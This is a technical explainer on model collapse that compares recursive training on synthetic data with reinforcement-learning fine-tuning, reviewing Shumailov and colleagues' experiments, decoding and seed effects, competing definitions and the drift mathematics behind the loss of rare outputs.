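# Model collapse, and whether it applies to reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

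## What are the two training loops being compared?

Model collapse is the degradation that occurs when each generation of a generative model is trained on the outputs of earlier ones, with rare outputs disappearing first. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the effect its usual definition in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* and reported it in a small language model. Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, a later stage of training that makes a language model more helpful or better at mathematics and code, also trains a model on its own outputs, but uses a reward to determine which of them count. Whether this also causes model collapse is an open question, and Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) described it as unclear for long training runs in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*. Ilia Shumailov and Yarin Gal worked on both papers.

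### A model as a distribution over outputs

A generative model can be treated here as a probability distribution over outputs. Suppose a toy model only completes the sentence "The bird on the fence was a ...", and gives "sparrow" probability 0.70, "robin" 0.20, "wren" 0.09 and "hoopoe" 0.01. "Hoopoe" is the tail of this distribution, the part to which the model gives low probability. Real language models generate one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Any particular long answer is therefore very improbable, so a "rare output" usually means a rare kind of answer, such as an unusual method of proof or a minority dialect.

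Sampling means drawing outputs at random according to these probabilities. A hundred draws from the bird model might give 72 sparrows, 19 robins, 9 wrens and no hoopoes.

Maximum-likelihood training instead starts from a dataset and adjusts the model's parameters to make that dataset as probable as possible. When the model is just a table of four numbers, the best fit is the observed frequencies, so a new model fitted to those hundred draws assigns the hoopoe a probability of zero. A neural network shares its parameters among all its outputs and almost never assigns an exact zero, so it would lose the hoopoe more gradually than this toy example suggests. Pretraining on web text and ordinary supervised fine-tuning are both maximum-likelihood training.

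Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y).$$

With logarithms to base 2, four equally likely birds have an entropy of 2 bits, and a model that always answers "sparrow" has an entropy of 0. The original bird model has an entropy of 1.20 bits, and the refitted model, which no longer answers "hoopoe", has 1.11. A model can therefore lose an entire kind of output while its entropy barely changes, so readers can miss the loss when a paper measures variety with a single number.

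Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a given text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a model that gives every token probability 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. For the bird model, the word "sparrow" has a perplexity of about 1.4 and "hoopoe" has one of 100. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model that scores it, and Shumailov and colleagues measure it in two ways. They use later models to score the original human test text, where a higher perplexity is worse. They also use the very first model to score text from later ones, where a low perplexity can be a bad sign because it may mean that the later models produce only what was most predictable to the first.

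### The recursive loop

Researchers train model 0 on human data, then train model 1 on samples from model 0, model 2 on samples from model 1, and so on. Each round is called a generation, and the models' output is called synthetic data. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, study the simplest form of this loop, in which they repeatedly apply maximum-likelihood estimation, or something close to it, to samples from the previous estimate.

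No step in this loop checks outputs against the world. Even if every model fits its data perfectly, the distribution changes from one generation to the next depending on which outputs happen to be sampled. This random change is called drift, and imperfect fitting adds further errors.

Shumailov and colleagues allow each new dataset to mix outputs of the newest model, data from the previous generation, and data from the original distribution. Their mathematical examples set the last two shares to zero, so that each model learns only from its immediate predecessor. The article originally set the wrong shares to zero, which would have excluded the newest model's outputs, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected this in *Author Correction*. Under a "replace" regime, each generation's outputs replace the earlier data, while under an "accumulate" regime, they are added to it.

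The same paper describes two stages of collapse. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, the model's distribution bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variance. Early collapse is harder to notice because most outputs still look fine.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, the model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it is a distribution over answers. A round starts with a prompt from a dataset. The policy generates one or more answers, something scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The next round samples from the adjusted policy. This is called on-policy training because the outputs come from the current version of the model. Drift still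 occurs, because each round uses only a finite sample, but selection also changes the distribution, because the algorithm favours some outputs over others.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists several ways this stage of training differs from classical reinforcement learning. The answer to one prompt does not usually determine the next prompt. The reward is for the whole answer, whereas a classical agent may receive one at every step. The policy also starts as a capable pretrained model, while a classical agent starts by behaving randomly. This last difference matters most for model collapse, because a randomly initialised policy has no tails worth protecting, but a pretrained one has learned from a large variety of human text and may lose some of that variety during reinforcement learning.

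This is one reason for the penalty in the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $D$, $y$ an answer, $r$ the reward, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

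$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets the price of parting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the penalty two jobs: it keeps the policy near the outputs on which the reward is accurate, and it maintains diversity, so that the policy does not settle on a single high-reward answer.

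How well it does the second job depends on $\beta$. The objective's exact solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose "wren" earns a reward of 1 and the other birds earn 0. At $\beta = 1$, the wren's probability rises from 0.09 to about 0.21, and the hoopoe's slips from 0.01 to just under 0.009. At $\beta = 0.1$, the wren's rises to more than 0.999 and the hoopoe's falls to about five in a million, which is above zero but so low that the model would almost never produce that answer.

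The direction of the divergence also matters, because the penalty weights each answer by the probability that the *policy* gives it. An answer that the policy no longer produces therefore contributes nothing to the sum. Removing the hoopoe and sharing its probability among the other birds in proportion gives a penalty of only $\log(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01. Maximum-likelihood training on data from a fixed source minimises the divergence in the other direction, from the data to the model, as Lambert shows for the case in which one model teaches another. That divergence is infinite if the model gives probability zero to anything the source can produce.

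### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The policy is then trained to score highly under the reward model. The raters need not see any of the answers the policy produces from then on.

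Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which targets the same penalised objective without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the objective's exact solution to express the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the policy can be trained directly on pairs of answers, with a loss that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

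The original, offline form of DPO uses preference pairs collected before training starts, often from a different model. The policy never trains on its own fresh outputs, so there is no loop, and offline DPO is a poor test of whether loops cause collapse. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned DPO into a loop in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. At every step of this online version, the current policy produces two answers, a language model picks the better one, and a DPO update follows. In their experiments, a large model from Google's PaLM 2 family judged the answers of a much smaller one. The update treats each pair as fixed data, even though the policy's own weights produced it. In that respect, a step of online DPO looks much like a step of training on synthetic data with a judge added. Online preference training consists of RLHF and online DPO.

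A verifiable reward replaces preferences with a program that checks the answer, for instance by running a test suite or comparing a number with the known solution. Lambert describes two published recipes that use this kind of training at different scales. Tülu 3, which is fully open, ended with a small run on about 10,000 prompts, while the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on checkable problems until its benchmark scores levelled off. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that training on verifiable rewards uses the same loop as RLHF but has different best practices for regularisation, the family of methods that includes the KL penalty. The penalty is therefore better thought of as a setting than as a fixed part of the loop.

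Researchers often evaluate such models with pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled attempts solves. This metric is useful for studying tails because a large k can reveal solutions that a model rarely produces. If a model finds the right method for a problem in 1% of attempts, a hundred independent attempts will find it at least once about 63% of the time.

### Prompts, judges and weights

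| | Recursive training (the 2024 language-model experiment) | Online preference training | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the prompts? | The original human text, cut into blocks | A prompt dataset | A set of problems with checkable answers |
| Who judges the outputs? | Nobody | A reward model or a language-model annotator | A program |
| Where do the weights start each round? | From an earlier model | From the policy as the last update left it | From the policy as the last update left it |

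The prompts in the two loops differ less than one might expect. Shumailov and colleagues had each model continue passages from the original dataset, so human text kept entering their loop as context, although the continuations used as training data were synthetic.

The two loops differ more in how they treat the weights. In that experiment, every generation restarted from an earlier model, so damage could only pass from one generation to the next through the data. Reinforcement learning normally discards samples after using them and carries the weights forward, so any lasting damage would have to be in the weights. The rounds also differ greatly in size. A generation of recursive training is a whole fine-tuning run, and experimenters run only a handful. The nearest equivalent in reinforcement learning is a single update, and Guo and colleagues trained for about 12,000 steps with batches of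 128. Comparing the two loops by number of generations is therefore not very meaningful.

Some procedures fall between them. Corrêa and colleagues give a language model a fixed set of planning puzzles and discard every attempt that an external validator rejects. They then fine-tune the model on the valid attempts, including those from earlier generations, to produce the next generation, so the weights carry over. If a puzzle has several valid attempts, they keep only the one with the shortest plan. This is recursive training on synthetic data, but they identify curation as its key departure from the assumptions behind model collapse.

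Commercial training pipelines also combine the two loops, which is why the comparison matters in practice. Post-training, the stage after pretraining, now relies largely on model-generated data. Lambert describes models writing new prompts, answering them, comparing the answers and filtering the results. The datasets have grown from on the order of 10 million tokens in Stanford's Alpaca (2023) to 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3 (2025). To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned a base model on more than 100,000 filtered samples from an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint. After a long reinforcement-learning run, the developers used the new checkpoint to generate most of a dataset of roughly 800,000 examples for another round of supervised fine-tuning, then applied reinforcement learning again. If either loop loses rare outputs, the other starts from a model or dataset that lacks them.

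### Mode collapse and catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting, an older term related to model collapse, happens when a network trains on a new task and loses its ability at an old one. For example, a model trained on birds and then retrained on ships may no longer be able to handle birds. In model collapse, the subject stays the same but the data represent it less and less accurately, which is why Shumailov and colleagues call the setting fundamentally different. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) defines forgetting to include any change in a model's predictions that comes from training on self-generated data, and describes the resulting explanation as tautological. This definition is consistent, but it doesn't distinguish the loss of a rare output from any other change, so this report keeps the two terms separate.

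Mode collapse was first named as a fault of generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of image generator. The generator covers only part of its training data, producing convincing sparrows, for example, and nothing else. The term describes a condition regardless of its cause, and a single training run on purely human data can produce it. Model collapse is a process that runs over generations and can end in mode collapse, among other conditions. Reinforcement learning can also cause mode collapse if the reward favours one kind of answer strongly enough. A fall in the variety of a fine-tuned model's outputs is evidence of diversity loss, and possibly of mode collapse, but it counts as model collapse in the 2024 sense only if it comes from the model's training on its own outputs and builds up from round to round.

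## What did Shumailov and colleagues find?

Shumailov and colleagues trained three kinds of small generative model on their predecessors' outputs, and all three got worse. They also proved that, in two idealised mathematical settings, the variety of a model's outputs eventually shrinks to nothing. Their language-model experiment is the closest of these results to fine-tuning in practice, but it is weak evidence for the theory because of how the models generated their text.

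The team posted a preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, in May 2023, and *Nature* published a revised version in July 2024. The preprint defines late collapse as the stage when a model blends separate clusters of the original data together. The *Nature* definition omits the blending and mentions reduced variance instead. The preprint also lists two sources of error, as Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) note in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, while the *Nature* version lists three.

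Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a process in which models' outputs end up "polluting the training set of the next generation", so that later models misperceive reality. Gal explained in *The Collapse of GPT* (Communications of the ACM) that collapse takes several steps, each depending on the output of the step before. Using synthetic data once, for example to supplement a scarce set of medical images, does not qualify. The definition sets no threshold for how much a model must degrade, which has caused much of the later disagreement.

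### Three sources of error

Statistical approximation error, which Shumailov and colleagues call the primary type, arises because the number of samples is finite. In the bird model, a hundred draws will include no hoopoe about 37% of the time. The error vanishes as the number of samples goes to infinity.

Functional expressivity error occurs when the model cannot represent the data's true distribution. Their example is fitting a single Gaussian, or bell curve, to data from two. If the two are centred on −4 and 4, each with a variance of 1, the best single curve is centred on 0, where there is almost no data. More samples would not help. On its own, this error arises only in the first generation, because a single bell curve can exactly represent the data that an earlier one produced.

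Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, such as the biases of gradient descent or the choice of training objective. The supplement gives an example in which the estimator penalizes complicated functions. Each refit shrinks some components of the estimated distribution more than others, even with infinite data. If one component kept 99% of its size per generation and another kept 90%, then after ten generations about 90% of the first would remain and about 35% of the second.

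These errors can offset or amplify one another. A more expressive network might recover more of the true distribution, or it might fit the sampling noise more closely and pass that noise on to the next model.

### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a dataset of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, on which they fine-tuned the next model. They continued for nine generations and ran the procedure five times with different random seeds.

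Before fine-tuning, OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on the Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning on the real articles brought this down to 34. When the researchers kept none of the original data and trained for five epochs (passes through the dataset), later models' perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, which implies a perplexity of roughly 54 to 62. That increase is substantial, but these models still predicted human text far better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning.

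In another version, they trained for ten epochs and included a random 10% of the original data in every generation, and the models degraded only slightly. Because the number of epochs also changed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping human text.

The researchers also used human data to choose between models. They used whichever model did best on real validation text as the starting point for later generations, and they note that collapse could therefore be more pronounced in practice. They did not test larger models or train language models from scratch, citing the carbon emissions.

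They also used the first fine-tuned model to measure the perplexity of text generated by later models. Over the generations, more of this text had low perplexity, meaning it was more predictable to the first model, but a small share contained new errors, with very high-perplexity sequences that the first model would almost never generate. Neither this measurement nor the test perplexity tracks any particular rare kind of text, such as a minority dialect, across generations, so the evidence that the language models lost the original tails is indirect.

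The paper's best illustration of the errors starts from a passage about who designed English parish church towers. The first fine-tuned model continues with a muddled but relevant passage about Perpendicular Revival churches. Generation 1 mentions St Peter's Basilica in Rome and also in Buenos Aires, and generation 3 repeats a phrase about the basilica. Generation 5 produces a list of languages from English to Kyrgyz, and generation 7 an interview with *The New York Times*. Generation 9 lists jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails, though only the black-tailed and white-tailed kinds exist. This is one continuation of one prompt, and it illustrates repetition and nonsense more than the loss of rare text.

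Language models often repeat themselves anyway, so Shumailov and colleagues checked whether repetition was causing the decline. They reran the experiment with a penalty of 2.0 on repeated text. Perplexity doubled compared with the original, and the models remained at least as susceptible to collapse, so repetition does not fully explain the decline. However, the penalty also distorts the generated text, because it pushes a model towards continuations to which it gives lower probability.

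### Gaussian mixtures and autoencoders

In the supplement, Shumailov and colleagues describe two experiments on simpler models that they trained from scratch. In one, they fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which represents data as a set of overlapping bell curves, to points from two artificial clusters. They then drew a thousand points from the fitted model, fitted a new model to those points and repeated the process. By round 50, the fitted model no longer resembled the original clusters, and by round 2,000 it had almost no variance.

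A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers and learns to turn such lists back into images. The researchers trained one on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, then trained each new one on images generated by the one before it. By generation 20, the images looked like a mixture of all the digits. When the researchers used the first model's encoder to compress the generated images, the compressed versions gathered closer to the average over the generations, and the tails of the distribution disappeared.

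These experiments are better evidence for the theory than the language-model experiment, because they draw their samples at random, as the theory requires. However, the models they use are much less like a modern language model.

### Beam search is not fair sampling

The theory assumes that each dataset consists of random draws from the model's own distribution. For the language models, Shumailov and colleagues used five-way beam search instead. At each step, beam search extends the five most probable partial continuations by one token and keeps the five most probable results, and at the end it returns the most probable one. It is a deterministic approximation to finding the most likely sequence, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and developers of conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned it.

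Beam search would return "sparrow" every time from the bird model, so the next model would lose the robin, the wren and the hoopoe in one generation. Because chance plays no part in this, drawing more completions would not prevent the loss. Nor would a perfectly expressive model or perfect training, so beam search fits none of the paper's three sources of error. It is a form of selection based on the model's own probabilities. The real experiment used thousands of different prompts, so its outputs still varied, but beam search removed variety within each prompt in the same way.

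The 2024 experiment already contained a strong kind of selection, which complicates any comparison with reinforcement learning. It can't be treated as recursion without selection when asking what a reward adds.

Drayson and colleagues tested how much the decoding method (the procedure for choosing tokens) matters. They used the same Wikipedia dataset with two small models, GPT-2 and the more recent SmolLM2. They gave each model 256 tokens of real text and had it write the next 256. For each generation, they fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the previous generation's continuations. The table shows the change from generation 0 to generation 9 for four of their six methods. The diversity score falls when a text repeats its own short word sequences, and human text scores 88.8.

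| Decoding method | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-2 diversity | SmolLM2 perplexity | SmolLM2 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-way beam search | 29.3 → 78.1 | 16.8 → 10.9 | 13.4 → 88.9 | 6.8 → 2.9 |
| Pure sampling | 29.3 → 58.6 | 94.9 → 99.8 | 13.4 → 14.8 | 90.8 → 91.6 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 29.2 → 44.6 | 87.8 → 25.1 | 13.4 → 23.7 | 83.0 → 24.4 |
| 50 most probable tokens only | 29.3 → 48.4 | 84.6 → 70.2 | 13.4 → 19.0 | 82.6 → 57.4 |

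With SmolLM2, nearly all the damage disappears when pure sampling replaces beam search. With GPT-2, more than half of the rise in perplexity remains, so beam search can't be the only cause. Oddly, the GPT-2 models' text became more varied than human text under pure sampling, while its score for similarity to human writing fell from 90 to 7 out of 100. This is late collapse in the sense that the text bears little resemblance to the original, but it lost no variety.

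The temperature result shows how a small bias builds up. Sampling at temperature 0.9 raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.9 and rescales, which slightly favours common tokens. In the bird model, one round at this temperature barely changes the probabilities. After nine rounds, even with perfect fitting and unlimited samples, the sparrow's probability rises from 0.70 to about 0.96, and the hoopoe's falls from 0.01 to under 0.00002.

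Few developers sample from a model without restriction. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* points out that if a model puts 3% of its probability on implausible tokens at each step, a 500-token answer is almost certain to contain at least one. Cutting off the least probable tokens avoids this, but the text used to train the next model then lacks part of the distribution's tail by design.

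### Does the damage level off?

In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) re-examined the preprint's perplexity curve. They read the curve as rising, then falling, then settling at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity, which is very different from continuing to get worse. If the first model scores 34, that range is about 38 to 51. This is lower than the 54 to 62 implied by the reported loss, perhaps because the two descriptions refer to different points on the curve.

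Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the language models did not collapse if collapse means unbounded loss, blended clusters or vanished tails. They seem to be right about unbounded loss, as far as nine generations can show, but the evidence is not enough to support their conclusion about the tails. A model's average perplexity can hold steady while its predictions of rare text get much worse, a distinction they make elsewhere in the paper.

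Beam search may also have caused the plateau. In tests by Drayson and colleagues, perplexity rose quickly under beam search and then began to level off, while under the random methods it rose roughly in a straight line through all nine generations. So the plateau is not strong evidence that perplexity would level off in models that sample at random, even though their perplexity rose less overall.

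Schaeffer and colleagues have since revised the paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference under the title *Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse Distract from Real World Threats*, and its abstract makes the same case. They object mainly to experiments that throw away all earlier data in each generation, but they still expect some loss of rare data and diversity.

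### Reused random seeds

Some fast collapses have a more mundane cause. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced one to vLLM, a program many researchers use to generate text from language models.

To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides each token's probability by its number and picks the token with the largest ratio. The random numbers follow an exponential distribution, so each token is picked with exactly its own probability. But if a researcher sets one random seed for a whole batch of prompts, every prompt gets the same random numbers at the same step. A token with a very small number is then picked in many unrelated continuations at once.

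Suppose that a token has probability $p$ and its random number is $x$. Averaged over the other tokens' draws, it wins in this share of the continuations:

$$w_x(p) = \exp\!\left(-x\,\frac{1-p}{p}\right).$$

If the wren's probability is $p = 0.09$ and its draw is $x = 0.05$, it appears in about 60% of the completions. Fine-tuning on these might move its probability halfway to that level, to about 0.35. If the researcher then reuses the seed, the draw is 0.05 again and the wren appears in about 91% of the completions. With a new draw every time, the wren's probability would only drift, with an expected change of zero.

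Liu and Han tested this on eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, the model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, a quality filter kept 2,100 of the results, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those. They mainly measured the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique. For two of the models, they tested all four combinations of whether prompts shared a seed and whether generations reused it. The table shows the change from generation 0 to generation 3.

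| Seed shared by all prompts? | Seed reused every generation? | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| Yes | No | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| No | Yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| No | No | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

The fast loss requires seeds to be both shared and reused. With both, seven of the eight models fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 by generation 3. The same seven stayed at 0.98 or above when each prompt got its own fresh seed.

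The repetition starts in the sampler, but training on repetitive text also changes the model's weights. Liu and Han used separate seeds to sample from the generation-3 StableLM-2-1.6B model from the run with the shared, reused seed. The fraction of unique sequences recovered to 0.82, but a phrase that had appeared in every continuation still appeared in 46% of the new ones.

Recursive training still degraded the models when the seeds were fixed. Five drifted slowly, and the perplexity of their text, as scored by another model, rose by between a third and roughly double over three generations. The other three became incoherent, producing word lists, strings of brackets or text that switched languages. Their text still scored as highly diverse because no two pieces of nonsense were alike, so a count of unique phrases would not detect this kind of failure.

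Most of the results come from one run per condition, with one fine-tuning recipe, and the fast loss did not appear at a temperature of 0.7. Liu and Han did not check whether reused seeds affected the *Nature* experiment, but the seeds cannot have affected its text generation in this way, because beam search makes no random draws. Beam search and a reused seed both push the model in a consistent direction, so the changes add up instead of partly cancelling out.

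Liu and Han did find the pattern in data that Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues released from another model-collapse study, which used the much larger Gemma-2-27B. In one round, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. (Joshua Kazdan and Rylan Schaeffer also wrote the critique of the *Nature* paper's definitions.) Liu and Han do not say how much this affected the study's conclusions. They also mention a reinforcement-learning codebase in which several copies of the text generator reportedly shared one stream of random numbers, so it makes sense to check the seeds before measuring diversity loss in reinforcement learning.

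### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues went through 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions of model collapse, which they group into three families: a model's average loss on real data, the shape of its distribution, and the value of additional data. They list a changed scaling law under both of the last two families, but it fits better under the value of data. The final column below shows how each definition could apply to a policy.

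| Family | Collapse means that... | Could one test it on a policy trained by reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on real data | 1. Loss rises catastrophically | Yes, by scoring human text at successive checkpoints |
| | 2. Loss rises at all | Yes, but the result would say little |
| | 3. Loss grows without limit | Only as a trend, since every run is finite |
| Shape of the distribution | 4. Variance or diversity falls towards zero | Yes, by sampling many answers to each prompt |
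| | 6. Clusters of real data disappear or blend | Yes, by sorting answers according to method |
| | 7. The tails of the real data disappear | Yes, by scoring known rare answers or using pass@k with a large k |
| | 8. Outputs appear that the real data do not support | Partly, since someone must also check whether the new outputs are any good |
| Value of more data | 5. The scaling law changes, so extra data help by a different amount | Hardly, since there is no obvious human dataset to compare with |

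The *Nature* paper and its preprint use several of these definitions. Early collapse is definition 7, and the preprint's late collapse is definition 6. The theorem about repeatedly fitted Gaussians shows both unlimited loss and vanishing variance. Schaeffer and colleagues accept the language-model experiment as collapse only under definition 8, because later models produced text that the first never would have. The rise in perplexity would also count under definition 2, the strictest standard.

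Researchers who define model collapse differently can draw opposite conclusions from the same result. In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on photographs of faces along with its own synthetic faces. A standard measure of the distance between real and generated images doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this model collapse because the images had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, whose co-authors include Schaeffer, concluded from the same figure in 2024 that adding synthetic data to the existing data avoids collapse, because the damage had stopped growing.

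This remains unresolved. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines collapse as falling performance when developers train successive models on increasing amounts of synthetic data, and its definition does not mention tails.

The definitions based on loss are the least useful for reinforcement learning. Maximum-likelihood training trains a model to predict a dataset, so a higher loss on human text means the model is worse at what it was trained to do. But a policy trained to solve mathematics problems may become worse at predicting ordinary web text simply because it now writes long, orderly solutions, and this would count as collapse under definition 2.

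Definitions 4, 6 and 7 are more promising, and 7 is the closest to what Shumailov and colleagues meant by early collapse. Measuring tails by sampling takes many attempts. If a policy uses a method once in a thousand attempts, researchers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. They can instead collect rare but correct answers in advance and compute the probability each checkpoint assigns to them. Pass@k is convenient but can miss the loss of a method, because a policy that drops the rarer of two correct methods still solves the problem with the other.

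Definition 8 is awkward for the opposite reason. By itself, it doesn't distinguish nonsense from a correct proof that the policy discovered during training, if the starting model would almost never have written either one.

A positive result on any of these tests would not establish the cause. A useful control would be to draw all the answers once from the starting model and train on them with the same reward. If variety fell just as far, selection would be enough to explain the loss without the loop of repeated sampling and training.

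## Why do rare outputs disappear under recursive training?

Rare outputs disappear because a finite sample can miss them by chance, and a model trained on that sample cannot bring them back. This process, called drift, is slow for any output that appears many times in each generation's data. Decoding settings and biased estimates can remove rare outputs much faster, and larger samples do not prevent that.

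### Losing an output by chance

Suppose a model is a table of probabilities, as in the bird example, and each new table records the frequencies in $M$ samples from the previous one. An output with probability $q$ is absent from all $M$ samples with probability $(1-q)^M$. For $q = 0.001$ and $M = 1{,}000$, this is about 37%, even though the expected number of copies is one. If the output is absent, its new probability is zero, so no later model can produce it.

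An output that survives the first sample can still disappear later, because the next sample is drawn using the output's new share. Shumailov and colleagues describe the process as an absorbing Markov chain. In a Markov chain, the next state, here the next table, depends only on the current one. An absorbing state is one the process can never leave. A table that gives "sparrow" probability 1 is absorbing, because every sample from it contains only sparrows. From any other table, there is some chance that all $M$ draws will be the same bird. Because there are only finitely many possible tables, this eventually happens with probability 1.

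The same argument gives each output's chance of being the one that remains. On average, an output's share in the next sample equals its present share, so its expected share stays at its starting value, $q$. Its final share must be either 1 or 0, so it takes over with probability $q$ and disappears with probability $1-q$. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved this for a simple model that predicts the next token in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*. In the bird model, the sparrow has a 70% chance of taking over and the hoopoe has a 1% chance. Even the sparrow has a 30% chance of eventually disappearing, so rare outputs differ from common ones mainly in how soon they disappear.

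Shumailov and colleagues extend the argument to neural networks by pointing out that computers store parameters with finite precision, so a network also has finitely many states. This guarantees total collapse only if the network can settle on a single output. In their supplement, they say that collapse may take a long time and that they cannot calculate how long without knowing the fitting procedure.

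### The parallel with genetic drift

Population geneticists have studied this process for about a century as the Wright-Fisher model. A population has $M$ members, and each member of the next generation copies its version of a gene from a randomly chosen member of the present one. No version has an advantage, and mutation never creates new ones. Even so, every member eventually has the same version, which geneticists call fixation. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) compares the process to the way rare surnames vanish from small villages, though nothing selects against them.

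*Structural Drift* (2010) applied genetic drift to chains of learners in which each one learns from the last. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) interprets the loss of diversity in language models as fixation by drift. The table model matches genetic drift exactly, so results from genetics apply to it directly. Applying them to a real model assumes that nothing favours some outputs over others and that nothing reintroduces lost ones, and both assumptions need to be checked.

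### Why tails go early and total collapse comes late

A simple measure of variety is the chance that two random draws from a model differ. Geneticists call it heterozygosity:

$$H = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2.$$

Now draw twice from a table fitted to $M$ samples. With probability $1/M$, both draws pick the same sample, so they must match. Otherwise they pick two separate samples, which differ as often as two draws from the previous model would. The expected value of $H$ therefore shrinks by a factor of only $1 - 1/M$ per generation, and after $k$ generations it is

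$$\mathbb{E}[H_k] = H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^k.$$

With $M = 1{,}000$, $H$ falls by about 1% in ten generations and takes 693 generations to halve. Over the same ten generations, an output that started with probability 0.001 has about an 84% chance of disappearing, so $H$, like entropy, barely reflects the loss of rare outputs.

Drift also reduces the variety of outputs in the tail, but on average it does not reduce their total probability. If a hundred outputs each start at 0.001, their total probability is 10%. After ten generations, only about 16 remain, but their expected total is still 10%, so the average survivor has become about six times more common.

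Suresh and colleagues proved that a word with $\lambda$ copies in the original data survives $k$ generations with probability at least $1 - \exp(-\lambda/k)$. They also found an exact formula for a closely related process in which the sample size varies randomly. The table uses this formula for outputs that remain a small share of the total.

| Expected copies in the first sample | Chance of surviving 1 generation | 10 generations | 100 generations | 1,000 generations |
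|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% | 2.0% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% | 18% |

An output's chance of surviving depends mostly on the ratio of its copies to the number of generations. It has an even chance if it has roughly a third as many copies as there are generations. Suresh and colleagues compared their bounds with simulations that started from Wikipedia text and generated a million tokens per generation. The bounds stayed close to the simulated results even for models that predict a word from the few words before it, which their proof does not cover. They conclude that models forget fairly common words and phrases slowly.

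Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, estimate when a model will first lose an output. They approximate the chance that output $i$ has disappeared by generation $k$ as $\exp(-2Mp_i/k)$, where $p_i$ is its original probability. Over many generations, this agrees with the formula behind the table. They then treat the outputs as independent and multiply their survival probabilities to find when the first loss occurs. In a simulation with 100 outputs and a million samples per generation, the first loss came after 45.6 generations on average, against a prediction of 46.4.

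### How long does total collapse take?

Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the number of generations until total collapse is proportional to the sample size, $M$, times the entropy of the original distribution. This is a good approximation when there are two possible outputs. The average is then about $2M$ times the entropy, measured with natural logarithms, or $1.39M$ generations for a fair coin.

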